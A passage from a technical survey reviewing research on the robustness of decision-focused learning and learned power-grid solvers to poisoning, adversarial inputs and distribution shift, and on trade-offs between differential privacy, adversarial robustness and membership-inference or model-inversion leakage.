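An early benchmark by Farhat (2023), *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, compared ten decision-focused methods with ordinary training, which minimizes prediction error. It tested them on finding the shortest path across a map from the game Warcraft, choosing a portfolio, and solving a knapsack problem built from half-hourly Irish electricity-market prices. The attacker knew the trained model and could shift each input by at most 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15. In one attack the attacker tried to raise prediction error, and in the other to raise regret.

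On the map and portfolio problems, the methods held up fairly well against both attacks. On the knapsack problem, the methods with the lowest regret beforehand suffered least from the attack on predictions and most from the attack on regret. Farhat suggests that training on regret ties these models closely to the best decision, so that a prediction error alone does little harm but an attacker who aims at regret has a clear target.

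Farhat hypothesizes that a method withstands attacks if it reaches good decisions through predictions close to the true values. The map and portfolio models mostly did so. The exception was the MAP method, which had the largest prediction error on the map problem and was also harmed most by attacks. In the knapsack problem, the models made good decisions from predictions that were far off, and they were more vulnerable.

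Prediction error is a poor test of this idea, however. Liu points out that multiplying all predicted costs by the same positive number does not change the decision in a linear problem. A decision-focused model may therefore have a large prediction error only because its predictions are on a different scale. In a linear model like the one Farhat used for the knapsack problem, a different scale does not make an attack easier. Halving every model weight halves the effect of a changed input, but also halves the gaps between items' predictions that the attack has to close.

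The attack on regret may also have been stronger against some methods than others. Because regret is flat almost everywhere, Farhat computed each attack from the smooth substitute used to train that method. If the substitute tracks regret poorly, the method may look robust only because the attack was weak. Farhat also judged robustness by the change from each model's performance before the attack, which favours models that already made poor decisions.

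Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, work out which prediction errors matter. For problems with a smoothly curved objective, they prove that the gradient of regret with respect to the prediction is

P · (ĉ − c)

as long as the same constraints stay at their limits. The matrix P rescales the prediction error by the curvature of the objective and removes the part that cannot move the decision.

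Suppose a firm must buy exactly 100 units and splits the order between two suppliers. If the model overestimates their prices by 3 and 1, the shared error of 2 has no effect on the order, because the firm has to buy 100 units anyway. The remaining errors, +1 for the first supplier and −1 for the second, shift part of the order to the second. An attacker therefore gains nothing by raising both forecasts equally. But if a new rule lets the firm buy fewer than 100 units, the shared error affects how much it buys. A model whose training didn't penalize shared errors may therefore do badly when the constraints change.

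Lee and colleagues derive a training method, PEAR, from this formula. When the problem is linear, PEAR can add back part of the removed error. It had lower regret than the competing methods in most of their tests, and it still performed well when they perturbed the constraints.

### Training on corrupted records

A forecast can also be wrong because of errors in its training records. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, proposed a defence for an operator who has many unreliable records and a few that are known to be correct. It gives less weight to the records that damage decisions:

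1. Fit the model to all the training records.
2. For each clean case, check whether the model leads to the right decision. If it does, find the rival decision that would take over after the smallest change in predicted costs. If it doesn't, look only at rivals that the true costs favour.
3. Estimate how each training record affects the gap to that rival. A record is helpful if it widens the gap around a right decision or narrows the gap around a wrong one.
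4. Give helpful records more weight and harmful ones less, then refit the model and repeat.

Step 3 relies on influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one record counted slightly more. Zhang and colleagues apply them to the reduced cost, which is how much the predicted total would rise per unit of movement towards a rival decision. A decision remains optimal as long as none of its reduced costs is negative.

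To test the method, they added random noise to the cost labels of 20% or 30% of the training records. Average regret over 100 runs was as follows:

| Problem | All records weighted equally | Clean cases only | Reweighted, five rounds | No corrupted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear problems | 0.356 | 0.418 | 0.345 | 0.279 |
| Shortest path, linear model | 1.003 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 0.851 |
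| Shortest path, neural network | 1.432 | 1.421 | 1.451 | 1.345 |

On the shortest-path problem with a linear model, reweighting removed 39% of the regret that the noise caused. The next best method, which applies influence functions to a substitute for regret, removed about 30%. On random linear problems, reweighting removed about 15%. With a neural network, five rounds of reweighting made decisions worse, probably because the estimates in step 3 are less accurate for nonlinear models and the errors build up. A simpler version with one round reduced regret to 1.396.

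Equal weighting does better when there are very few clean cases, because the weights are then unreliable. An operator with many clean cases can discard the noisy records and train on the clean ones alone.

These experiments used random errors, which are easier to withstand than errors chosen by an attacker. Zhang and colleagues do prove that, under certain conditions, a record gets less weight if someone has altered its costs to favour a rival decision. But the clean cases have to be secure, because anyone who can alter them can influence the weight of every other record.

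### Poisoned power-dispatch solvers

Grid operators often recalculate the cheapest generation schedule every 15 minutes, and a learned solver can do this much faster than a conventional one. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025), Agah, Li and Mohammadi poisoned the training data of three such solvers, which differ in how they handle constraints:

- The penalty method adds a penalty for violations to the training loss but does not check the finished schedule.
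- DC3 predicts some of the variables, calculates the others from the grid's equations, and then moves the result towards the feasible region in a fixed number of steps.
- LOOP-LC passes the network's output through a formula that always gives a feasible schedule.

The attacker knows the training data and roughly how the network is designed. The attacker changes the recorded demands to try to make the solver schedule more generation than the grid needs. Agah and colleagues measured the optimality gap as a share of the lowest possible cost, and the feasibility gap as the average distance from a schedule to the nearest feasible one.

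| Solver | Optimality gap before | After | Feasibility gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 11.4% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11.0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the attack, LOOP-LC never violated a constraint, although its optimality gap nearly tripled. The other two solvers lost both optimality and feasibility. DC3 had been the most accurate before the attack, so accuracy on clean data did not predict robustness.

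LOOP-LC's built-in feasibility probably also limited its loss of optimality. Its schedules have to match supply to demand, so the attacker cannot make it schedule too much power and can only move production to more expensive plants. This protection depends on correct demand figures when the solver is in use. If an attacker falsified those as well, LOOP-LC would return a schedule that is feasible for the wrong demand.

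The attack was also unusually strong. It could change every training input by up to 75%, so a demand of 100 MW could appear as anything from 25 to 175 MW. Agah and colleagues argue that such changes would be hard to notice because most values in their data were very small. The solvers were trained on only 200 samples, all from one 200-bus test grid. A real attacker might be able to alter only some of the records. Differential privacy would help little against the attack tested here, because group privacy weakens with each altered record and this attacker can alter all of them.

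Agah and colleagues suggest testing adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. However, this defence can make a model leak more about its training records.

### The worst inputs for a power-flow network

A learned solver can also make large errors even when its training data is sound. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched for such errors in a network that predicts voltages and power flows from generator settings and demand. The network has about 7.5 million parameters and was trained on 48,600 solved cases for a 14-bus grid. Parker used an optimiser to look for inputs within the grid's normal operating limits where the network's prediction was furthest from the solution of the physical equations.

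The largest errors were 3.7 per-unit in reactive power and 0.08 per-unit in voltage, where per-unit means a multiple of the grid's reference value. On the 87 bad inputs that Parker found, the mean squared error was 0.7, compared with 0.0003 on the training data.

In a second search, Parker looked for the smallest change to a training case that would hide a dangerous voltage. The network had to predict at least 0.94, the permitted minimum, while the true voltage was 0.90 or lower. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, and most successes needed changes to no more than two inputs. In one case, changing a single generator's voltage setting by 0.04 was enough. A planner who relied on the network would have accepted an infeasible schedule.

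Because these inputs lie within normal limits, an operator could encounter one even without an attacker. Average test error does little to reveal them. The search may also have missed worse cases, since it held demand fixed and used a solver that can stop at a local optimum. Parker suggests training on more cases with voltages near the lower limit. An operator could also check each prediction against the physical equations, but this would reduce the speed that makes the network attractive.

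### Robust optimisation and its price

The defences so far change the model or its training data. Robust optimisation leaves the forecast alone and changes how the operator chooses a decision. The operator lists the costs that seem possible, the uncertainty set U, and solves

minimise over x the maximum over c in U of f(x, c)

Suppose supplier A charges 10 ± 4 and supplier B charges 12 ± 0.5. A is cheaper on the central forecast, but in the worst case A costs 14 and B costs 12.5, so B is the robust choice. B costs 2 more than A on the central forecast, which is the price of robustness, and saves 1.5 in the worst case.

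The choice depends on the range the operator considers possible. If A's price could vary by only 2 in either direction, its worst case would be 12 and the robust choice would be A. If the range is too wide, the operator pays for protection against events that will hardly ever happen.

Worst cases become even less realistic when there are many uncertain costs, because they will rarely all be high at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim addressed this with an uncertainty budget, Γ. Each cost cᵢ may rise by up to dᵢ, but at most Γ of them rise in full. The worst-case cost of a decision x, with no negative quantities, is then

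Σ cᵢxᵢ + the sum of the Γ largest values of dᵢxᵢ

Suppose a firm buys ten items and can choose between a supplier like A and one like B for each. If all ten prices can rise, the A suppliers cost 140 in the worst case and the B suppliers cost 125, so the firm chooses B for every item. If at most five prices can rise (Γ = 5), the A suppliers cost 120 and the B suppliers 122.5, so the firm chooses A. If at most six can rise (Γ = 6), the costs are 124 and 123, so the firm chooses B, which costs 20 more than A under expected conditions.

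If each A price is equally likely to be 4 above or 4 below its forecast, independently of the others, the bill for all ten exceeds 120 only about 5% of the time, so a budget of 5 may be enough. If an attacker could raise all ten prices, or if all ten depend on the price of fuel, the budget should be 10.

*Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of budget for equipment failures. Many US grid operators must run the grid so that it survives any single outage. Planning for three simultaneous outages is far harder, because a simulated grid with 4,622 nodes has about 38 billion possible combinations of three.

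Donti and colleagues avoided checking them all by allowing partial outages that add up to at most three. This turns the choice of outages into a continuous problem, so an algorithm can follow gradients to a damaging combination, adjust the schedule to withstand it, and repeat. The resulting schedules led to three to four times fewer violations than ordinary ones, and the calculation took 21 minutes on a laptop. But unlike exact robust optimisation, the method does not guarantee finding the worst combination.

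### When the whole distribution may change

Distributionally robust optimisation protects against a change in how often different outcomes occur. Let P₀ be the distribution in the records and D a measure of distance between distributions. The operator solves

minimise over x the maximum of E_P[f(x, c)] over all P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ

Suppose supplier A's past prices were 6 half the time and 14 the other half, while B always charges 12. A's average is 10. If the share of high prices could rise to 70%, A's average would be 11.6 and A would still be the better choice. If it could rise to 80%, the average would be 12.4 and the robust choice would be B. Ordinary robust optimisation would choose B in either case, because it compares B's price with A's highest price, 14.

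Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, apply the idea to decision-focused learning by training a predictor on the distribution that makes its decisions worst. They point out weaknesses in two common choices of D. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. The distributions in a set built on it can differ in how often A charges 6 or 14, but none can include a price of 20, since no record has one. The Wasserstein distance measures how far outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it allows new prices, but the resulting problem is often intractable and the usual approximations can be too cautious.

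Wen and colleagues instead search for bad distributions with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into realistic data. They adjust the generator to produce cases where the predictor leads to poor decisions, while limiting how poorly the generator may fit the original records. In simulations of allocating computing power to a language-model service, their method did better than conventional distributionally robust training across several shifted datasets, on average and in the worst case.

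The operator still has to choose how large a shift to prepare for. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) analyses an approach that sets an acceptable cost τ instead of a radius ρ. It then looks for a decision with the smallest k for which

E_P[f(x, c)] ≤ τ + k · D(P, P₀)

holds for every distribution P. The value k, the fragility measure, limits how fast the expected cost can rise as conditions move away from those in the records. Here too, stronger protection against shifts has a cost when conditions stay the same.

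### Why a large shift may do little harm

Both approaches depend on D. But a shift that is large by standard measures may leave the best decision unchanged, while a small one may change it, as in Liu's route example. Suppose A costs 10 and B costs 12. If B's price rises to 30, the Wasserstein distance is 18, but A is still the best choice and regret is zero. If A's price rises to 12.5, the distance is only 2.5, but B is now cheaper, so a firm that stays with A has a regret of 0.5.

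An operator who sets ρ from past shifts may therefore prepare for the wrong shifts. Covering the rise in B's price requires a ρ of 18, and the set then also includes a price of 28 for A. A fixed-price contract at 20 would look like the robust choice, although it costs twice as much as A under expected conditions.

The same can happen with stock levels. In another of Liu's examples, three types of customer have visibly different demand distributions, but the best order for each is 10 units because it depends only on the 70th percentile of demand, which is the same for all three.

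In *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, Liu and Liu (2026) measure the difference between two distributions by regret instead of physical distance. They pair the outcomes of one distribution with those of the other and, for each pair, calculate the regret under the second outcome of the decision that is best for the first. The optimistic version of their measure uses the pairing with the lowest average regret, and the pessimistic version uses the one with the highest.

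The measured regret depends heavily on how forecasts are paired with prices. Suppose A's price is 6 or 14 with equal probability both before and after a supposed shift, and B charges 12. The optimistic measure pairs equal prices and gives a regret of zero. The pessimistic measure pairs unequal prices. If the firm expects 6 when the price is 14, it chooses A and loses 2. If it expects 14 when the price is 6, it chooses B and loses 6. The pessimistic measure is therefore 4, even though the distribution has not changed. If forecasts and prices are independent, the average regret is 2. The optimistic measure alone can greatly understate the regret from a shift if the forecasts do not track the outcomes.

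The new measure is also easier to estimate. The error of an estimated Wasserstein distance typically shrinks as n^(−1/d) for n records and d uncertain quantities, so with ten quantities, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many records. For the optimistic measure in linear problems, the rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on d, because only a finite number of decisions can be optimal.

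### Training for the worst cases

The conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst share α of cases, lies between the overall average and the single worst case. If every price within each supplier's original range is equally likely, it is 14 − 4α for A and 12.5 − 0.5α for B, and the two are equal at α ≈ 0.43. A firm should therefore choose B if it cares about the worst 20% of cases and A if it cares about the worst 60%.

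*Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds this measure into decision-focused learning. Its model generates many possible values for each unknown cost instead of predicting one. An optimiser then chooses the decision with the lowest average cost over the worst share α of them. Training adjusts the model to reduce regret, while a second term in the loss keeps its output close to the real data.

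Their main comparison covers three synthetic problems with very noisy data and two based on real records. The table gives average regret as a percentage of the best possible result, using the most nonlinear version of each synthetic problem. SPO+ is a widely used decision-focused method.

| Problem | Ordinary training | SPO+ | Distributionally robust training | Gen-DFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | 16.2 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
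| Knapsack | 21.1 | 22.9 | 21.5 | 19.3 |
| Shortest path | 45.8 | 81.8 | 39.8 | 13.4 |
| Electricity scheduling | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Hospital beds for COVID-19 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

Gen-DFL had much lower regret on the portfolio and shortest-path problems. Its difference on the knapsack problem was small compared with the variation between runs, and it showed no gain on hospital beds. For the two real tasks, Wang and colleagues calculated regret with a second model fitted to the data, so those results also depend on that model's accuracy.

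All the figures in the table use α = 1, so they measure average regret and not the worst cases. They show the benefit of predicting a whole distribution instead of a single value. In a separate portfolio experiment, models trained with α = 0.5 had lower regret in bad outcomes than models trained with α = 1, and their advantage grew as the test concentrated on worse outcomes. These bad outcomes came from the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment tested protection against ordinary bad luck, not against an attacker or a distribution shift.

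## Experiments on privately trained models under attack and under shift

Selvi and colleagues did not test their private classifiers against an attacker, and Agah and colleagues poisoned learned solvers that had no privacy protection. Researchers who test privacy and robustness together have mostly used image classifiers, so their results apply only partly to decisions.

If training with noise makes labels easier to flip, it may also make it easier to change which route a learned solver picks from a fixed list. Findings about leakage carry over fairly well too, because leakage depends more on how the model fits its training records than on how its output is used.

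A model with higher accuracy under attack can still have higher regret. Suppose an attacker can flip 20% of one model's route choices, all between routes whose costs differ by 0.4, and 5% of another model's choices, all between routes whose costs differ by 5. The first model is less accurate under attack, but its average regret is 0.08, compared with 0.25 for the second. Classifiers also have no constraints on their outputs, so these tests cannot show whether an attacked decision would still be feasible.

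### Adversarial training and membership inference

In adversarial training, the defence that Agah and colleagues suggested for dispatch solvers, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. The developer looks for parameters θ that

minimise the average over training records of: the maximum of loss(θ, x + a, y) over all changes a of size at most r

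Here x is the input, y the correct answer and r the largest permitted change to any one input value. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a group of training records.
2. For each record, move the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, pull it back if the total change exceeds r, and repeat. This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. Update the model so that it does better on the altered inputs.

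Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. For a hospital's model, this could reveal that someone was a patient. Models tend to be more confident about records they have trained on, so in the simplest version the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence in the correct answer exceeds a threshold.

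Researchers usually test the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. With δ = 0, differential privacy limits any such attack to

accuracy ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3.

### Robust models leak more about their records

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) were among the first to measure the effect of one defence on the other, in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. They compared ordinary training with six defences against evasion. The results below are for PGD training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Attack sizes are in steps of brightness out of 255, and each robust model was tested against attacks of the size used in its training.

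| Attack size in training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked new images | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 93.7% | 100% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 91.2% | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

The attack on the last model was more accurate than a guarantee of ε = 1 would allow. Training against larger changes increased the leakage, and so did attacking a larger share of the training images.

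Adversarial training requires the model to fit a neighbourhood around each training record, which Song and colleagues compare to adding "virtual training points". The last model did this for 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a record and check whether the model stays confident, to help infer whether the record was in the training set. Individual records also influenced the robust model more. When Song and colleagues retrained the models without some images, the robust model's confidence in those images changed more than the ordinary model's did.

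Leakage seems to depend on how closely a model fits its training data, and robustness seems to affect leakage mainly because it usually requires a closer fit. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, three defences that train on a provable worst-case bound lowered inference accuracy from 57.1% to at most 52.7%, but those models fitted poorly, with 75% to 90% accuracy on their unaltered training images. Song and colleagues then applied one of these defences to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, few enough for the model to fit well. Inference accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.5% as they increased the attack size to 0.75, then fell to 72.7% at 1.5, where the fit was worse again. Jamie Hayes's *Provable trade-offs between private & robust machine learning* (2020) gives a compatible theoretical result, that an adversarially trained model can leak more or less than an ordinary one, depending on the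 attack size and the number of training records.

Two later papers support the main finding. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) also links the leakage of robust models to overfitting. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) used a different attack, which infers sensitive attributes shared by the images in a class, and found that robust models leaked more even when they were much less accurate.

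Researchers have changed how they measure the leakage, though. Song and colleagues mostly used one confidence threshold for all records, but some images are easy for any model to classify, whether or not it trained on them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) explains that using a separate threshold for each record makes the attack much stronger. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) does this by training many models with and without the record and checking which group the target model resembles. The 2019 figures may therefore understate the risk to people with unusual records.

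However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found LiRA considerably weaker against models trained with measures to prevent overfitting. Its positive guesses were also much less reliable when members were rare. For example, an attack might detect 75% of members and wrongly flag 25% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 75% of those it flags are members, but if only a tenth are, that share falls to 25%.

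*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) points out that even models that generalise well can leak a small subset of their training data, so preventing overfitting does not protect everyone whose data was used. Measures against overfitting may also help adversarially trained models less, since under attack these models typically perform much better on training data than on new data.

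For a learned solver, the privacy risk depends on where the training problems come from. If the developer simulated them, knowing that a problem was in the training set reveals nothing about a real person or firm. If they are a utility's past demands or a hospital's past cases, adversarial training could make them easier to identify as training data.

### Private models under evasion attacks

To see what DP-SGD does to robustness against altered inputs, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same network with ordinary SGD and with DP-SGD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The private model had ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. They then attacked both with 40 steps of PGD:

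| Attack size (pixels from 0 to 1) | Ordinary model | Private model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 96.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.8 |

The private model's lower starting accuracy explains little of the gap at attack size 0.1, where the ordinary model kept 81% of its correct answers and the private model kept 63%. At larger sizes the gap narrows only because both models fail. Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated the distance from each image to the nearest point where the predicted label changes, which was on average about 16% shorter for the private model. On CIFAR-10, where the private model was 11.2 points less accurate before any attack, they compared only the shape of the boundaries and found that the distance was about 11% shorter for the private model.

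However, some private models appeared more robust. When Tursynbek and colleagues raised the clipping threshold C well above 3, accuracy under strong one-step attacks rose. They suggested that large gradient noise might help a network find more robust solutions.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, offered a less favourable explanation, called gradient masking. PGD and similar attacks use the model's gradient to decide how to alter an input. If most gradients are zero and the rest are very large, they give the attack little guidance, and it may fail even though a small change to the input would cause an error. Boenisch and colleagues found both signs of masking, the zero gradients and the very large ones, in private models.

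To get around the problem, they used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels. It starts from an image the model gets wrong and moves step by step towards the original, keeping the prediction wrong. The table gives its success rate on MNIST against a network modelled on the one that had shown the earlier robustness. As before, the noise has a standard deviation of σC.

| Training | Changes of length up to 1 | Changes of length up to 2 |
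|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 70.9% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 26.6% | 77.6% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 5 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 100% |

The model with σ = 2 and C = 5 is a clear case of masking. A strong attack that uses gradients needed changes of length 1.34 to defeat it on every image, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary model, so it looked more robust. The Boundary Attack then succeeded against it on 95.3% of images with changes of length 1 or less. (*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), an overview, presents the rise from 19% to 95% as an increase in membership inference, but the figures are success rates for evasion.)

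The three models with σ = 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee, because in DP-SGD the noise and the largest possible influence of a record both grow in proportion to C, so ε depends on σ and not on C. Yet the attack's success at length 1 ranges from 21.6% to 86.9% across these models. Much of the loss of robustness in these tests comes from tuning. Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so a larger C meant larger random steps. With C = 1, the private model withstood changes of length 2 better than the ordinary one.

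The result also depends on the network design. On LeNet, every private model was easier to attack at length 1 than the ordinary model. The figure was 27.5% for the ordinary model and 38.5% for the private model with C = 1 and σ = 1.3.

Boenisch and colleagues also tested whether images altered to fool one model would fool another. Images prepared on ordinary models fooled privately trained ones more often than the reverse. An attacker may therefore not need access to a privately trained model if a similar public one exists.

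### What the theory of noisy training explains

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse how DP-SGD learns in a small network. Each input in their model has two parts. One contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other is random background. Training should turn the network's weights towards the features, while the privacy noise pushes them in random directions. The feature-to-noise ratio compares the two:

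F = ‖u‖ / σₙ

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the feature and σₙ the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. For a type of case that makes up a share γ of the data, the bound on the ordinary test loss contains a privacy term of order

m / (Λ · γ · F), with Λ = C / (‖u‖ + σ_p·√d)

where m is the number of neurons per class, d the length of each part of the input and σ_p the spread of the background. Λ accounts for clipping. Rare cases and cases with faint features therefore lose the most. In Xu and Chen's synthetic data, the most common type has a feature of strength 4 and makes up 44% of cases, while the rarest has strength 0.5 and makes up 11%. With σ_p = 0.2 and d = 100, the privacy term is about 13 times as large for the rarest type. A delivery firm's private cost model might similarly do worst on roads with few journeys and weak patterns.

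Under attack, the bound gains an extra term. After T training steps, for an attacker who can change each input value by up to r, it is of order

[T·C/m + √(T·d)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀] · r · d

The expression in square brackets is an upper bound on the size of the weights, which matters because larger weights magnify any change to the input. Clipped gradients can move the weights by at most C per step, or T·C over T steps. The noise adds up like a random walk, so it grows more slowly, to √(T·d)·σₙ. The last term comes from the random starting weights, whose spread is σ₀.

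More noise raises this bound, and Xu and Chen conclude that DP-SGD makes networks easier to attack. But an upper bound can rise without the actual loss rising, and noise may contribute little to the bound. With 10,000 steps, C = 1, σₙ = 0.0067 (the value for groups of 600 in the earlier DP-SGD example) and d = 1,000, the first term in the brackets is 10,000/m and the second, which comes from the noise, is only 21/m. The first term probably overstates how much the weights grow, because it assumes that every gradient pushes them the same way. Even so, the bound alone is not enough to identify noise as the main cause.

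The result also assumes that the features of different types of case are unrelated (orthogonal) and stronger than the background, which must be at least as strong as the privacy noise. Each training group must contain a fixed share of the dataset, and the trained network must never be perfect on any test case. For the ordinary loss, Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound that rises with the noise, so the argument that noise causes harm is stronger there.

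Their test on real images also leaves the question open. They trained private models on MNIST at ε = 3 and weakened the features by shrinking each digit inside a wider border. As the border grew to 75%, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% without an attack and from 95% to 1% under attack. They did not attack a non-private model trained on the same images, and smaller digits would probably make any model easier to attack.

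Zhang and Bu found that private models need not be less robust. Their paper, *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022), includes an analysis of linear classifiers. Boenisch and colleagues' results with C = 1 are consistent with this finding, at least for one network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, concludes only that DP models may be more vulnerable, particularly at higher noise levels. Together, the experiments show that DP-SGD can greatly reduce robustness when badly tuned, but they do not show that a given ε reduces it by a fixed amount.

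### Using both protections at once

DP-SGD can be combined with adversarial training, but this takes more computation and can require more noise. The privacy accounting still works if the operator creates each altered input from a single record and the current model, then clips its gradient as usual, because one record can then move the sum of gradients by at most C. If the operator creates five altered versions of each record and clips each gradient separately, one record can move the sum by up to 5C, and the noise has to be five times as large for the same ε. Averaging the five gradients before clipping avoids the extra noise. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes that the extra versions also greatly increase training time and memory use.

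The noise added for DP can also cancel out part of the gain from adversarial training. *DeMem* (2024) therefore restricts only the records that the model memorises most, which is meant to reduce leakage with less damage to performance. This may help against known attacks, but it does not replace DP, which has to cover every record.

An operator could instead add noise to the inputs of a finished private model and certify its predictions, as PixelDP does. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that the operator can't tell from such a certificate whether someone has already altered the input.

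### When hiding faces makes a model easier to fool

Two studies from 2026 examine a different kind of leakage, model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct private information about the people in its training data. Model inversion can also target models that set drug doses, but these studies concern face recognition. The attacker has full access to the model and uses an image generator to search for a face that the model identifies as a chosen person. The studies define leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognises as that person.

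In July, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, compared undefended models with three defences against inversion. None of the three is differentially private. MID and BiDO try to limit how much the network's internal values depend on the input image, and TL-DMI uses the private images to train only part of the network. The table gives the results for one large network on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs:

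| Defence | Leakage | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attacks of size 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 91.1% | 0.0% |

Torp and colleagues then fitted a regression to 18 models, which covered two face datasets and two network sizes. It predicts leakage from accuracy without an attack and accuracy under attacks of three sizes. The fit was very close, with an adjusted R² of 0.934 for a linear regression and a pseudo-R² of 0.952 for a version suited to percentages. Accuracy without an attack added almost nothing to the prediction once accuracy under attack was included.

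A regression with five coefficients can fit 18 models closely without predicting new ones well, and the individual estimates are uncertain. In the second version, a one-point reduction in leakage is associated with a 5.4-point loss in accuracy under attacks of size 0.0005, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 58.3. In the linear version, the interval for that attack size includes zero.

The attacks were also tiny. Every model scored close to 0% at the usual size of about 0.031, so the researchers used sizes of 0.0025 and below. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store, so an attacker would have to feed numbers directly into the network. Decision systems often take numbers directly, such as demand in megawatts, but few real measurements are precise enough for a change that small to matter.

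Torp and colleagues explain the pattern by the features a model uses. Some features are visible to people, such as the shape of a face. Others are faint and help predict the right person, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. A model that relies on faint features is easy to fool, and it also contains little that an attacker could use to rebuild a recognisable face.

They tested this explanation by deliberately making models less robust. They took a photograph of one person, added a tiny change that made the model identify it as someone else, and trained the model to give that other person's name. They trained five of ten networks this way, and leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers assigned the training method at random.

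In October, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) extended the comparison to 13 types of model, including adversarially trained ones. Again, none of the defences used DP. The July regression predicted this wider set poorly (pseudo-R² = 0.317), and some models leaked much less than expected from their robustness.

Part of the reason was that the standard attack had failed against them. Changing the loss function and making the step size ten times larger raised leakage from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defence called NegLS. Measured leakage also depended on the classifier used to evaluate the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, the standard classifier recognised 43.0% of the faces, while an adversarially trained one recognised 90.1% of the same images.

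Smith and colleagues refitted the regression on the original defences and undefended models and used it to predict the others:

| Attack | Judge | Pseudo-R² on other models | Typical error in leakage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Stronger | Standard | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Stronger | Robust | 0.740 | 15.6 |

The relationship therefore extends beyond the original three defences, but robustness predicts how much a model leaks only roughly, with a typical error of about 16 points. The choice of judge can also raise or lower the result. For the undefended model on FaceScrub, the robust judge recognised 46.3% of the faces, compared with 82.3% for the standard one.

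We cannot conclude from these studies that DP makes models easier to fool. DP hides a single record's contribution, whereas an inversion attack recovers what a class looks like. Torp and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network trained on images with 97.8% of their pixels deleted. The attack still produced recognisable faces 59% of the time, compared with 63% for an undefended network of similar accuracy. In face recognition, each class is also one person with many photographs, so DP applied to single photographs would protect that person only weakly.

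### Private training when the data shift

Distribution shift can widen the accuracy gap between private and ordinary models even without an attacker. Tursynbek and colleagues tested their two MNIST models on images with 31 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. Average accuracy was 90.7% for the ordinary model and 74.7% for the private one, so the gap grew from 2.6 points on clean images to 16 points on corrupted ones.

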